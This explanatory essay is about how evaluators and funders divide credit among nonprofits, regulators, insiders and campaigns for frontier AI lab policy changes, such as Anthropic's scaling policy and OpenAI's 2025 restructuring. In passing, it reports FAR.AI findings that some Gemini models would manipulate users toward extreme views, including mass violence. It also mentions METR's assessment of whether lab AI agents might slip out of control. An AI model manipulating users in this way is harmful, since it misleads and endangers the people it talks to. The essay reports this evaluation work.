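# Dividing credit when several organizations claim the same frontier AI lab policy change

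## Why one lab decision can have several claimants

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what they do to limit the risks from their models is voluntary, so philanthropic funders pay nonprofits to influence their choices. When a lab changes a policy, several parties may each report the change as an achievement: the nonprofit that proposed it, the campaign that demanded it, the foundation that funded either of them, and the employee who argued for it in meetings. An evaluator comparing these organizations has to decide how much credit each should get for the same change.

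The policy change may be a published commitment about what the lab will do under given conditions. It may also be a governance change that alters who controls the company, as OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did, or a new testing practice, such as letting outside researchers examine a model before release.

### How outsiders and insiders contribute

Both outside drafting and argument inside a company shaped responsible scaling policies. Such a policy lists dangerous capabilities a model might acquire and the safeguards the lab would then need. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, credited the initial formulation to METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit where he directs policy, with input from advisers such as Paul Christiano in early 2023. He added that many people had since built on the idea and that the companies had proposed their own versions.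 METR makes a similarly limited claim on its website, saying that it "prototyped an approach" and that many developers later adopted policies built on it.

Holden Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he too worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. The third version of the company's policy came out in February 2026, after he had pushed for the change for about a year, and he wrote, "I take significant responsibility for this change." GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an outside research centre, also names him as the leader of the work.

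These statements are compatible because they are about different results. METR's is about an idea and its spread across the industry, while Karnofsky's is about a revision that undid some of the older requirements and moved away from what he calls "hard commitments". A funder who recorded both under "responsible scaling policies" would be treating a change and its partial reversal as one result. People can also disagree about whether the revision was an achievement. Karnofsky thinks it will reduce risk, but he expected it to upset some readers.

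Outside evidence can also lead a lab to change its policy. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tests whether models will try to talk users into harmful beliefs. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade users on extreme topics in their evaluation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any persuasion request. A comparison like this also puts pressure on the company that is behind, because the public can see which one it is.

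Rivals and governments, as well as campaigners, put pressure on labs. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment of its models, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same. Both companies also signed an accord at the White House that included a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an evaluator embedded in a lab should have no other significant commercial business with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026). Anthropic then announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz,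 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), began his account with Altman's pledge instead and judged that the agreements fell short of it. Anthropic's example, the White House, the letter writers and OpenAI's own staff may all have contributed to those agreements, but an outsider cannot tell from the announcement which of them did.

Outsiders can also go to court or petition a regulator, and the threat alone may change a company's plans. Funders contribute less directly, by paying for the drafting, the tests or the lawsuit, and then report the outcome to their own donors.

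A contributor is any person or body whose action may have helped bring about a policy change, whether or not it claims credit. A claimant is a contributor that says, publicly or to a funder, that it helped cause the change. The White House may be a contributor to OpenAI's agreements without appearing in a grant report, and a list of only claimants would leave it out.

### One donation, counted four times

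Charities ran into this problem with donations, where the arithmetic is easier to follow. *Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey Savoie, 2018) is about organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has. It opens with a story about the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where separate groups estimated the deaths from separate diseases. A staff member added up the figures for malaria, diarrhoea, tuberculosis and measles in one poorer country, and the total was more than the number of deaths from all causes there.

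Savoie then imagined a donor who hears about effective altruism from one charity, Charity Science, and reads the blogs of two more, Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save. The donor signs the giving pledges of both and gives $1,000 through GiveWell, which recommends charities. Suppose each of the four groups spent $500 to win this donor over. Each counts the $1,000 as its own result and reports that it raised two dollars for every dollar spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

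Each group may be right that the donation would not have happened without it, and Savoie thought that such errors arise even when everyone is careful and honest. Problems arise when somebody adds the four reports together, or funds all four groups because each one shows a ratio of two to one. He saw the same pattern in the founding of a new charity, Fortify Health. The founders could claim all the credit, and so could Charity Science, since the founders believed Fortify Health would not exist without its support. The early donors also had a case for some of the credit. If five parties are each required for something and each takes full credit, together they have claimed 500 per cent of the credit.

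The problem is still open. In its announcement of the webinar *Measuring Counterfactual Impact in Effective Giving* (2026), Rethink Priorities, in partnership with the large funder Coefficient Giving, offered charities a more standardized way to work out which donations would have come in anyway.

### The terms, in an invented example

Unlike in the case of Savoie's donor, some of the contributors to a lab's decision may have been able to stand in for one another. In an invented example, a lab adopts a safety rule worth 100 units, where a unit is whatever measure of good the funder uses. An insider, meaning an employee or board member who argues for the change from within, pressed for the rule. Group A drafted it. Campaigns B and C both put public pressure on the lab, and either one would have been enough. Group D had nothing to do with the rule but, working alone, won a change worth 60 units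 elsewhere. Group D is in the example because a funder always has somewhere else to put the money.

| Party | Part | Spending | If this party alone had been absent | Counterfactual impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insider | Argued for the rule inside the lab | No grant money | No rule | 100 |
| A | Drafted the rule | $2m | No rule | 100 |
| B | Public campaign | $1m | Rule adopted, because of C | 0 |
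| C | Public campaign | $0.5m | Rule adopted, because of B | 0 |
| D | Won a separate change alone | $2m | No separate change | 60 |

The last column shows counterfactual impact, which is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without one contributor. The insider and A are necessary contributors because the change would not have happened if either had been absent. B and C are redundant contributors because either campaign would have filled the other's role. If both had been absent, the rule would not exist, so B and C have a counterfactual impact of 100 as a pair but none individually.

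The four figures for the rule add up to 200, twice what the rule is worth, but this doesn't mean any of them is wrong. The insider's 100 comes from comparing the actual world with one where only the insider is missing, and A's 100 comes from comparing it with one where only A is missing. Both comparisons measure the loss of the same 100 units. Adding the figures together is double counting, because it treats individual claims to one result as if they were separate results. If B and C, which each saw the lab give way after they campaigned, also report the whole rule as their own victory, the four claims come to 400.

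A credit share avoids this because it is the fraction of a result's value assigned to one contributor, and all the fractions add up to one. A credit rule turns the facts about who contributed into shares, and there are many such rules. The crudest gives each of the four claimants an equal quarter, or 25 units, so a campaign that wasn't needed for the lab's decision gets as much credit as the group that wrote the text. The Shapley value, a more refined rule, gives each contributor the average of what it adds across every order in which the contributors could have joined.

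The example also assumes that C would have sufficed without B and that no one else would have drafted the rule. With a real lab, people can only estimate whether either is true, and their estimates are often contested.

### What people mean when they ask about credit

Someone who asks how much credit A should get may be asking what A changed, whether A deserves recognition, or whether A should receive the next grant. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

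Counterfactual impact measures what an organization changed, which is 100 for A and zero for B. Recognition depends on other things. B's staff may have worked as hard as anyone and had no way of knowing that C would carry the campaign without them. The insider may have risked a career. It would be odd to tell B that its work merits nothing because somebody else was also doing it. Credit shares suit recognition better than counterfactual impact does, because they can divide one result among several parties without inflating it.

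Where the next dollar should go depends on marginal cost-effectiveness, which is the good that dollar would do, rather than the average good done by past dollars. If A now wants to take its rule to a second lab where no insider is sympathetic, its 100 units at the first lab are a poor guide to what it can do there. And if C has closed in the meantime, B's next campaign could be indispensable even though its last one made no difference.

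In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), Mowshowitz, who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, sees a "super strong case" for funding the AI Futures Project retroactively. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI and gave up what looked to be most of his net worth to keep his right to speak, and Mowshowitz credits him with opening the way for others at OpenAI to speak too. Mowshowitz also lists the project as needing no money right now, so the case for giving it more is weak even though it deserves a lot of recognition.

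But he does not want funders to keep the two wholly separate. He argues that asking only what one more dollar can do rewards organizations for putting their most valuable work at risk and punishes those that protect it. If he is right, a funder has a practical reason to pay something for past success, because other organizations will notice how it treats successful ones.

### Why influence stands in for reduced risk

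All of this applies to charity in general, but it weighs more heavily on people who fund AI safety, because they cannot observe the reduction in risk they are paying for. The catastrophe they fear has not happened, and no dataset contains its probability. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) said that evaluations often cannot accurately predict how a system will behave in the real world. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a randomized controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If Anthropic cannot determine how risky its own models are, an outside funder has little hope of measuring how much one new rule reduced the danger.

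Funders look instead at whether a lab changed what it does, which they can see. Mowshowitz sees the "highest value in organizations that influence lab or government AI policies", provided that they influence them in the right direction. This makes double counting harder to catch than it was for Savoie. Anyone could check the four reports against the $1,000 his donor gave, but influence has no total to check against. Many organizations also work on the same few decisions, because there are only a handful of frontier labs. A company has little reason to announce who persuaded it.

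In *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), Founders Pledge, which advises donors, cites a past change at one company to support funding for a different task. The $500,000 grant to FAR.AI pays for evaluations that FAR.AI is developing for the European Union's AI Office. According to Founders Pledge, FAR.AI had earlier found that Gemini refused a plain request concerning mass violence but was willing to use manipulation to win users over to such violence. Founders Pledge reports that after FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation evaluations and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. That figure measures how a model responds to certain requests. Founders Pledge does not estimate how much safer anyone became, and it is hard to see how it could have.

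Credit also depends on whether Google's work came after FAR.AI's disclosure, which a reader cannot establish because Founders Pledge gives no date for the disclosure. King (2026) gave Google's account in March 2026, in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, and did not mention FAR.AI. She described nine studies with more than 10,000 participants and wrote that these evaluations were the foundation for testing Gemini 3 Pro, which did badly in FAR.AI's February results. If Google's work was already under way before the disclosure, FAR.AI changed less than the grant summary suggests. But King's silence about FAR.AI does not prove that it had no effect. The two accounts may also concern different work, because King notes that her research leaves out safeguards on dangerous topics such as terrorism, which Google tests separately.

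## Recording the change and the claims: OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

The invented lab adopted one rule once, and nobody disputed what the rule was. Real changes are messier, so before estimating what anyone contributed, an evaluator has to write down what changed, when, and what each party has said about its own part. OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 is a good example because several of the parties published accounts of it. It also produced two results, almost six months apart, which are easy to record as one.

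OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can outperform people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm controlled by the nonprofit, and in 2024 it made plans to end that control.

### The reversal and the concessions

Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review of OpenAI's plan on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and the state's attorney general supervises charities on the public's behalf. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, also investigated. OpenAI did not publish the plan until 27 December 2024. Under the plan, a public benefit corporation, which must consider a social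 mission as well as its shareholders' interests, would run the business. The nonprofit would become a shareholder and pay for charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation with the same mission as the nonprofit, and investors would hold ordinary shares, without the old limits on their profits.

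The attorneys general spent the following months on the revised plan. OpenAI and Bonta's office set out their agreed terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the plan, counted 20 concessions that the two offices had obtained before agreeing not to object (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). Much of this table comes from the campaign's comparison of the old plan with the outcome.

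| | Plan of December 2024 | Announcement of 5 May 2025 | Agreements of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control of the business | The new corporation | The nonprofit | The nonprofit appoints the directors and can remove them |
| Mission of the new corporation | No commitment | Same as the nonprofit's | Same as the nonprofit's |
| Safety and security decisions | No role for the nonprofit | No detail | Directors may consider only the mission, and a nonprofit committee can halt a release |
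| State oversight of the business | Very little | No detail | Regular meetings, and 21 days' notice of certain changes |
| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about $30bn | "Big", but no figure | 26 per cent, or about $130bn |

The May reversal determined who would control the business. The October agreements defined that control and included powers that OpenAI had not mentioned in May, such as the power to halt a release. They also put in writing some promises from the May announcement, including the nonprofit's control and the shared mission. A party that reported the reversal and then all 20 October concessions would count those two commitments twice.

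Bonta's memorandum has 21 numbered promises, the first of which keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California. Not For Private Gain may have arrived at its figure of 20 by leaving that one out. Jennings's press release lists eight. These are different ways of dividing up much the same agreement, so an evaluator would do better to record the two or three most important terms than to report a total.

The size of the gain also depends on what the evaluator compares the outcome with. Several of the promises keep something that OpenAI already had. Under the memorandum, for example, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt a release. This is a large gain compared with the December plan, but much narrower than the nonprofit's power before 2025, when it could manage the whole business. Not For Private Gain made both comparisons, calling the outcome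 "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal and also "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Either description is of little use to a funder unless the baseline is stated with it.

Measuring the nonprofit's stake in dollars can overstate what the negotiation achieved. The stake rose on paper from about $30 billion to $130 billion, but OpenAI also grew a great deal in that time. Not For Private Gain put the earlier figure at about 19 per cent of the company at a $157 billion valuation, or 9 per cent at $340 billion. At those valuations, a 26 per cent stake would have been worth about $41 billion or $88 billion. Anyone who reported winning an extra $100 billion for charity would be taking credit for OpenAI's growth as well as for the negotiation. The nonprofit also gave up its right to all profits above the old limits, and OpenAI has not published enough information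 for outsiders to estimate the value of that loss.

Some critics doubt that there was a result. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, has since provided some evidence. He testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its questions had held up others. But Not For Private Gain (2026), which reported the testimony, pointed out that the public has few details of when or why this happened. The committee had its powers before the restructuring. If the delays came before October 2025, the concessions did not cause them, although they may have kept such delays possible.

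The record should therefore separate what OpenAI promised from what it has done. For instance, OpenAI agreed that within a year at least one director besides Kolter would sit only on the nonprofit's board. With about two months left, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not named one. It also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff of its own to oversee the business.

### Who may have contributed

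Either attorney general could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, so both rank near the top of the list. The others mostly tried to persuade a judge or the attorneys general to step in.

The advocacy group Encode (2024) announced a legal brief on 29 December 2024, two days after OpenAI published its plan. Encode argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, and asked the federal judge hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit for immediate relief. On 9 April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Not For Private Gain published its open letter that month. Former OpenAI employees were among those who asked both attorneys general to block the plan, as O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*.

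Some of these groups overlap. Four people signed Not For Private Gain's statement on the outcome: Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee; Tyler Whitmer and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST); and Nathan Calvin of Encode. If an evaluator lists Not For Private Gain, LASST, Encode and the former employees as four independent contributors, one letter could appear in the record four times. It is safer to create one entry for each piece of work, such as the April letter or the December brief, and list everyone who contributed to it.

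Musk helped found OpenAI and put $38 million into it before he fell out with its leaders. He sued in 2024, and about a week before the reversal a federal judge dismissed some of his claims and let others go to trial. He lost that trial on 18 May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and it did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. His company xAI brought a separate appeal that summer, about trade secrets, as International Business Times Australia explained in *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

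Musk's defeat is weak evidence of whether the lawsuit influenced the reversal. In May 2025 OpenAI was facing a trial whose outcome it could not know, and that may have been enough to change the board's mind. The verdict does rule out any claim that Musk won nonprofit control in court.

Musk may also have contributed unintentionally. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit's board special powers to defend against a takeover by Musk. The nonprofit ended up with similar powers over directors. If the report was right, OpenAI had its own reason to want one of the main commitments that the attorneys general later said they had secured.

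Investors had a different kind of influence, since OpenAI needed their money. Sam Altman told reporters in May that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a fully normal company, but that the new plan was good enough. PYMNTS, in *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*, quoted him saying investors were "happy to continue to fund us". Their consent may have been necessary for the compromise, but that doesn't mean they pushed for it. If they wanted more than they got, they were one of the obstacles the other contributors had to overcome.

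OpenAI's board made the decision. Board chair Bret Taylor and Altman both explained it publicly on 5 May, and neither named a director or employee who had argued for it. An insider like the one in the invented example could therefore have been necessary to the decision without appearing in the record.

### What each party has said

An evaluator can sort statements about a result by how much they assert. Saying that an act *caused* a result means that the act produced it, while saying that it *contributed to* the result means that it helped. Someone who *called for* a result only asked for it and may have had no effect.

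More statements belong in the table. When the restructuring was complete, Bonta told Fortune (2025) what his office had secured. On the same day, Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) gave OpenAI's account of the final changes. Whitmer discussed the outcome a week later in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI*. Musk's words come from his response to the verdict, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

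| Speaker and date | Source | Exact words | Result | What the speaker asserts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor for OpenAI, May 2025 | OpenAI | "after hearing from civic leaders and engaging in constructive dialogue" | Reversal | Others contributed to it |
| Taylor for OpenAI, October 2025 | Taylor | "We made several changes as a result of those discussions" | Concessions, and perhaps the reversal | Talks with the attorneys general caused it |
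| Jennings, October 2025 | Delaware Department of Justice | "After engagement and prompting by Jennings and her colleague" | Reversal | She and Bonta contributed to it |
| Jennings, October 2025 | Delaware Department of Justice | "secured commitments from the company" | Concessions | She caused them |
| Bonta, October 2025 | Fortune | "We secured concessions" | Concessions | His office caused them |
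| Not For Private Gain, November 2025 | Not For Private Gain | "extracted 20 concessions from OpenAI" | Concessions | The attorneys general caused them |
| Not For Private Gain, November 2025 | Not For Private Gain | "everyone whose efforts improved this outcome" | Outcome as a whole | Advocates and attorneys general contributed to it; no claim for itself alone |
| Whitmer of LASST, November 2025 | 80,000 Hours | "wind at their back" | The attorneys general's challenge to OpenAI | Groups like his contributed to it |
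| Encode, December 2024 | Encode | "too important to sacrifice" | Nonprofit control | Called for it |
| Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, April 2025 | OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) | Petition to "protect the charitable nature of OpenAI's assets" | Action by Bonta | Called for it |
| Former employees and charities, by May 2025 | O'Brien and Beaty | Asked officials to "block its planned restructuring" (reporters' words) | An end to the plan | Called for it |
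| Altman on investors, May 2025 | PYMNTS | "happy to continue to fund us" | The May plan | Investors accepted it |
| Musk, May 2026 | The Free Press Journal | "stealing a charity" | The restructuring, which he had sued to undo | Called for its undoing |

Three of these entries had to be "called for" because they predate the reversal. In December 2024 Encode could ask for nonprofit control but could hardly take credit for saving it. A larger claim would appear in a group's later annual reports and grant applications. If an evaluator searches those and finds nothing, the entry should read "no claim found" and list the documents searched and the date, because a blank could mean either that the group made no claim or that nobody looked. Even a thorough search that finds nothing doesn't show that the group had no effect.

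Exact wording matters because people use different words for the same agreement. Bonta called its terms "concessions", Jennings called them "commitments", and Taylor called them "changes". In the memorandum they are "Representations" that OpenAI made. "Concessions" suggests that OpenAI gave up something it wanted to keep, which is plausible for the power to halt a release but much less so for a headquarters in California. Summaries can also change the wording. One chapter of the 80,000 Hours episode is titled "Scrappy resistance probably worked", but the summary heading on the same page uses "worked" without "probably", so a funder who read only the summary would miss the uncertainty.

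"After" is the hardest word in the table to classify, because strictly it means only that one thing followed another. Taylor used it in May and Jennings used it in October. Jennings also used "prompting", which makes her claim stronger. By October Taylor was using "as a result of", which is plainly causal, but he did not say which changes he meant. He was describing nearly a year of talks, so he could have meant the reversal as well as the final terms.

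The documents support the claims about the concessions much better than those about the reversal. Bonta's promise not to object depends explicitly on the representations in the memorandum, so anyone can see what OpenAI gave and what it got in return, though it might have offered some of the terms anyway. Nobody has published anything similar for the decision in May. The evidence for that decision is the order of events and the parties' own accounts, so an evaluator should record only that several parties probably contributed.

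Dates can at least narrow down what the advocates did. Jennings opened her review in October 2024, before Encode's brief, the April petition or the open letter. Bonta said in October 2025 that his office had been investigating for a year and a half, which would put its start in the spring of 2024. So none of those three documents started either review. They may still have made both offices more determined, which is all Whitmer claimed. By his account, groups like his influenced the attorneys general, who then influenced OpenAI. Any credit the groups deserve for the concessions is therefore already part of what Bonta and Jennings claim, and adding it separately would count it twice. How much the groups changed has to be estimated, and the lawyers in the two offices who read the groups' letters are best placed to help.

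### What the speakers stand to gain

OpenAI knows more than anyone about why it changed its mind, but it had reasons to credit some causes and leave out others. In May it still needed both attorneys general not to object. Crediting civic leaders and constructive talks flattered the two offices and made the reversal look like a willingness to listen. Neither Taylor nor Altman mentioned Musk's lawsuit in the announcement, and saying it had worked would have helped a rival who was about to face them in court.

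They did not identify the civic leaders either. Ten days later, OpenAI replied to the April petition, telling Bonta that it "advances serious misconceptions", but also said it valued the work of civic leaders. The petitioners may have been among the leaders OpenAI had listened to, or OpenAI may have meant people it had chosen to consult. The petitioners cannot use the May announcement alone as proof that OpenAI acknowledged their influence. In his October post, Taylor credited only the talks with the attorneys general. Rob Wiblin, the host of the podcast, said OpenAI had not made the changes very conspicuous in its announcement.

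Jennings and Bonta had to explain why they allowed a restructuring that many petitioners had asked them to block. That decision looks better the more substantial the concessions sound. Their states also stood to benefit if the deal went through. The memorandum describes OpenAI as bringing California thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars of economic benefit a year. Delaware gets part of its income from companies that incorporate there. The Office of Senator Chris Coons, in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), praised the agreement for reinforcing the state's "position at the forefront of corporate governance".

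Advocates who want funding for their next campaign benefit if people think the last one worked, but they also have to show that there is still something to campaign about. Describing the outcome as "a substantial improvement" that is still contrary to OpenAI's mission serves both purposes, though that doesn't make the description untrue. Not For Private Gain also relies on the attorneys general to enforce the terms, so it has a reason to be generous to them.

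William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, called Musk's lawsuit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", while Musk said he was protecting charitable giving in America. Musk owns a company that competes with OpenAI, and Savitt's job was to discredit the suit, so neither man is a neutral witness to the other's motives. Musk's motives may not matter much for dividing credit, because a lawsuit brought for selfish reasons can put as much pressure on a board as one brought on principle.

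OpenAI, its opponents and the attorneys general all say that the attorneys general obtained changes to the final terms. Because these parties have opposed interests, their agreement is stronger evidence than any one of their statements, even though OpenAI has reason to stay on good terms with its regulators. The case that the advocates influenced the reversal is weaker, because it rests on their own account and on OpenAI's mention of unnamed civic leaders.

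### A survey and a pair of pledges in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk from AI, grades AI companies on safety. For its latest index, seven outside reviewers scored nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the institute's survey of the companies. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions".

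The claim is only that the survey contributed to a discussion. Tegmark did not name a company or a decision in the remarks that Axios quoted. His evidence was that more than half of the companies had completed the survey, after little or no interest at first. Five of the nine did so, which suggests that they care about their grades. But a company can care about its grade and respond only by filling in the form more carefully.

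The companies' public actions suggest the opposite. The same index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The survey might have prevented something worse, but someone inside one of these companies would have to confirm that. Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is also weak evidence of the survey's influence, because the places are relative. xAI's drop from fourth to seventh could by itself account for one of the two places Meta gained. The record should list Tegmark's statement as "contributed to internal discussions", with no policy change beside it. The institute has an interest in people believing that its survey matters, and a funder could reasonably ask it for one example.

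In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. The steps that followed, METR's access at Anthropic and OpenAI's agreements with its assessors, could each have had different contributors. An evaluator should record the pledges and each later step as separate results, as with the reversal and the concessions.

Only requests made before September 2026 can help show who called for embedded evaluators, since a later request cannot have prompted the pledges. The evaluators' open letter demanded independence for evaluators, so it should be recorded as having "called for" that independence. The letter is not in itself evidence that its signatories brought about the decision to host evaluators. Anthropic's example may have prompted OpenAI's pledge, and Anthropic would gain from that, since a safeguard puts a company at less of a competitive disadvantage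 if its rivals adopt it too.

When OpenAI tied its agreements to the White House accord, it explained which promise it was keeping but not who had persuaded it to make one. METR is an obvious candidate for some of the credit, since it does this kind of work and got the access at Anthropic. Yet METR's donations page doesn't mention the pledges among its examples of what supporters have paid for. It lists a study of how long a task AI agents can complete, a trial of AI's effect on programmers' productivity, and a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside the leading companies might slip out of control. These are all research projects, and METR presents them only as examples, so the omission doesn't amount to a denial of influence.

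The pilot assessment may have contributed to the pledges. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, and if they did so before the pledges, it may have shown two of them that they could accept an outside evaluator working closely with them. METR has an interest in whether it gets credit, because its work depends on access to the companies, though it refuses donations from their employees, which removes one possible conflict. Before crediting METR with the pledges, anyone assigning credit would want a dated request for embedded access and confirmation from someone at Anthropic or OpenAI that it made a difference.

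## Estimating what each organization changed

Even if someone at Anthropic confirmed that METR influenced the pledge on embedded evaluators, it would still be unclear how much. Anthropic might have made the same pledge a few months later anyway. An evaluator can only estimate METR's effect by comparing what happened with what would have happened without METR, which nobody observed.

### Taking one contributor away

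The evaluator imagines that one contributor was absent, works out how everyone else would have reacted, and subtracts the value of that outcome from the value of the real one. In the invented example, the insider and A each got 100 and each campaign got zero, so the credit totaled 200 for a rule worth 100.

An estimate of A's impact should account for how others would have acted differently without A, which is easy to forget. If the insider would have given up on the rule and used the same goodwill to win a smaller safeguard worth 25 units, A's impact would be 75. If instead C joined the campaign only because A had a draft ready, and would otherwise have won a change worth 30 units at another lab, A's impact would be 70. Reactions can also raise the figure. If other groups saw A succeed, abandoned projects that were making no progress and copied its method, A's impact would include what they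 gained by switching.

The sum of the figures exceeds the value of the result when several contributors are each necessary, and falls short of it when contributors can replace one another, as B and C could. Both effects occur in the invented example, and they can cancel out. If the lab had needed no insider, the figures would have been 100 for A and zero for each campaign, for a total of 100. That would look like a correct division of the rule's value, but the campaigns would get no credit even though the lab needed one of them. An evaluator therefore can't check the individual figures by seeing whether they add up to the value of the result.

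The evaluator should remove whatever the decision is about. A donor considering only B should remove B alone. A funder who paid for both campaigns and wants to know what the money achieved should remove both, which gives 100.

### Asking for a date instead of a percentage

A researcher at Founders Pledge objected to the idea of credit itself in his reply to Savoie's warning about double counting. When Founders Pledge was looking at policy organizations, it at first asked them how much credit they should take for a particular change. They gave answers like "40%", and he didn't know what that meant. A group might mean that it did 40 per cent of the work, or that the change had a 40 per cent chance of failing without it. A group that did 40 per cent of the work could still have had no counterfactual impact if another group would have done the same work.

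Founders Pledge found it more useful to ask when the campaign and the policy change would have happened if the organization had not acted. The researcher admitted this was also a very difficult question. But a date means the same thing to everyone, so an evaluator can ask a lab employee or another campaign for their estimate and compare the answers.

He also gave a case in which dividing credit equally overstates what one organization changed. A hundred organizations work for a big policy change, and any 50 of them would have been enough. Removing one makes no difference, so a donor who funded just one achieved nothing, yet an equal division would give that organization a hundredth of the credit. Equal division can also give too little credit. If a party with a million voters wins an election by a single vote, each of those voters was decisive, but an equal share would be one millionth.

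This is a strong argument for a donor choosing one organization, but it is less helpful to someone who funds many. A funder who paid for 51 of the 100 caused the change, because the other 49 would have been too few, even though no single grant affected the outcome. Each organization's estimated impact also depends heavily on how many campaigned. If exactly 50 had, each would have been necessary, and one more would have reduced everyone's impact to zero. Nobody knows a real lab's threshold that precisely, so in practice the estimate for one organization will be a probability.

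Someone from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, doubted that the problem was common. The charity rarely claimed more than 30 per cent of the impact of a career change, and it usually assumed that the person would otherwise have made the same move six months to four years later. If every organization made such modest estimates, their claims would seldom add up to more than the total impact. Savoie's examples are more alarming because each party was necessary for the whole result.

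A date also gives the evaluator a simple formula:

Counterfactual impact = yearly value of the policy × years by which the contributor advanced its adoption

An organization gets credit only for years when the policy is in force. Suppose organization A drafts a rule worth 20 units a year and the lab keeps it for five years, for a total of 100 units. If nobody else would ever have drafted the rule, A gets credit for all five years. If another group would have drafted the same rule two years later, A's impact is 40 units. If the lab then drops the rule after one year, A's impact is only 20 units, because there would be no rule in the second year with or without A.

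This assumes that the policy would have ended on the same date whenever it began, perhaps because a new competitor appeared. But if the lab would have kept the policy for five years from whenever it adopted it, A only made those five years start two years earlier. A's work would then have been worth something only if the two years gained at the beginning mattered more than the two lost at the end.

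### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted about 29 months. It began on 19 September 2023, when the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect (Anthropic, 2023). In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described the policy's most notable part as a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The policy's third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

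The pledge lasted 29 months, so its direct benefits cannot have lasted longer. A group that brought it forward by six months can claim six months of benefit, but one that brought it forward by four years can claim only 29 months. If METR and someone inside Anthropic were both necessary, each could claim up to 29 months, but their claims would cover the same period.

The pledge would probably have ended at about the same time even if Anthropic had adopted it later. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic would have faced those competitors in early 2026 even if the pledge had been one year old instead of two.

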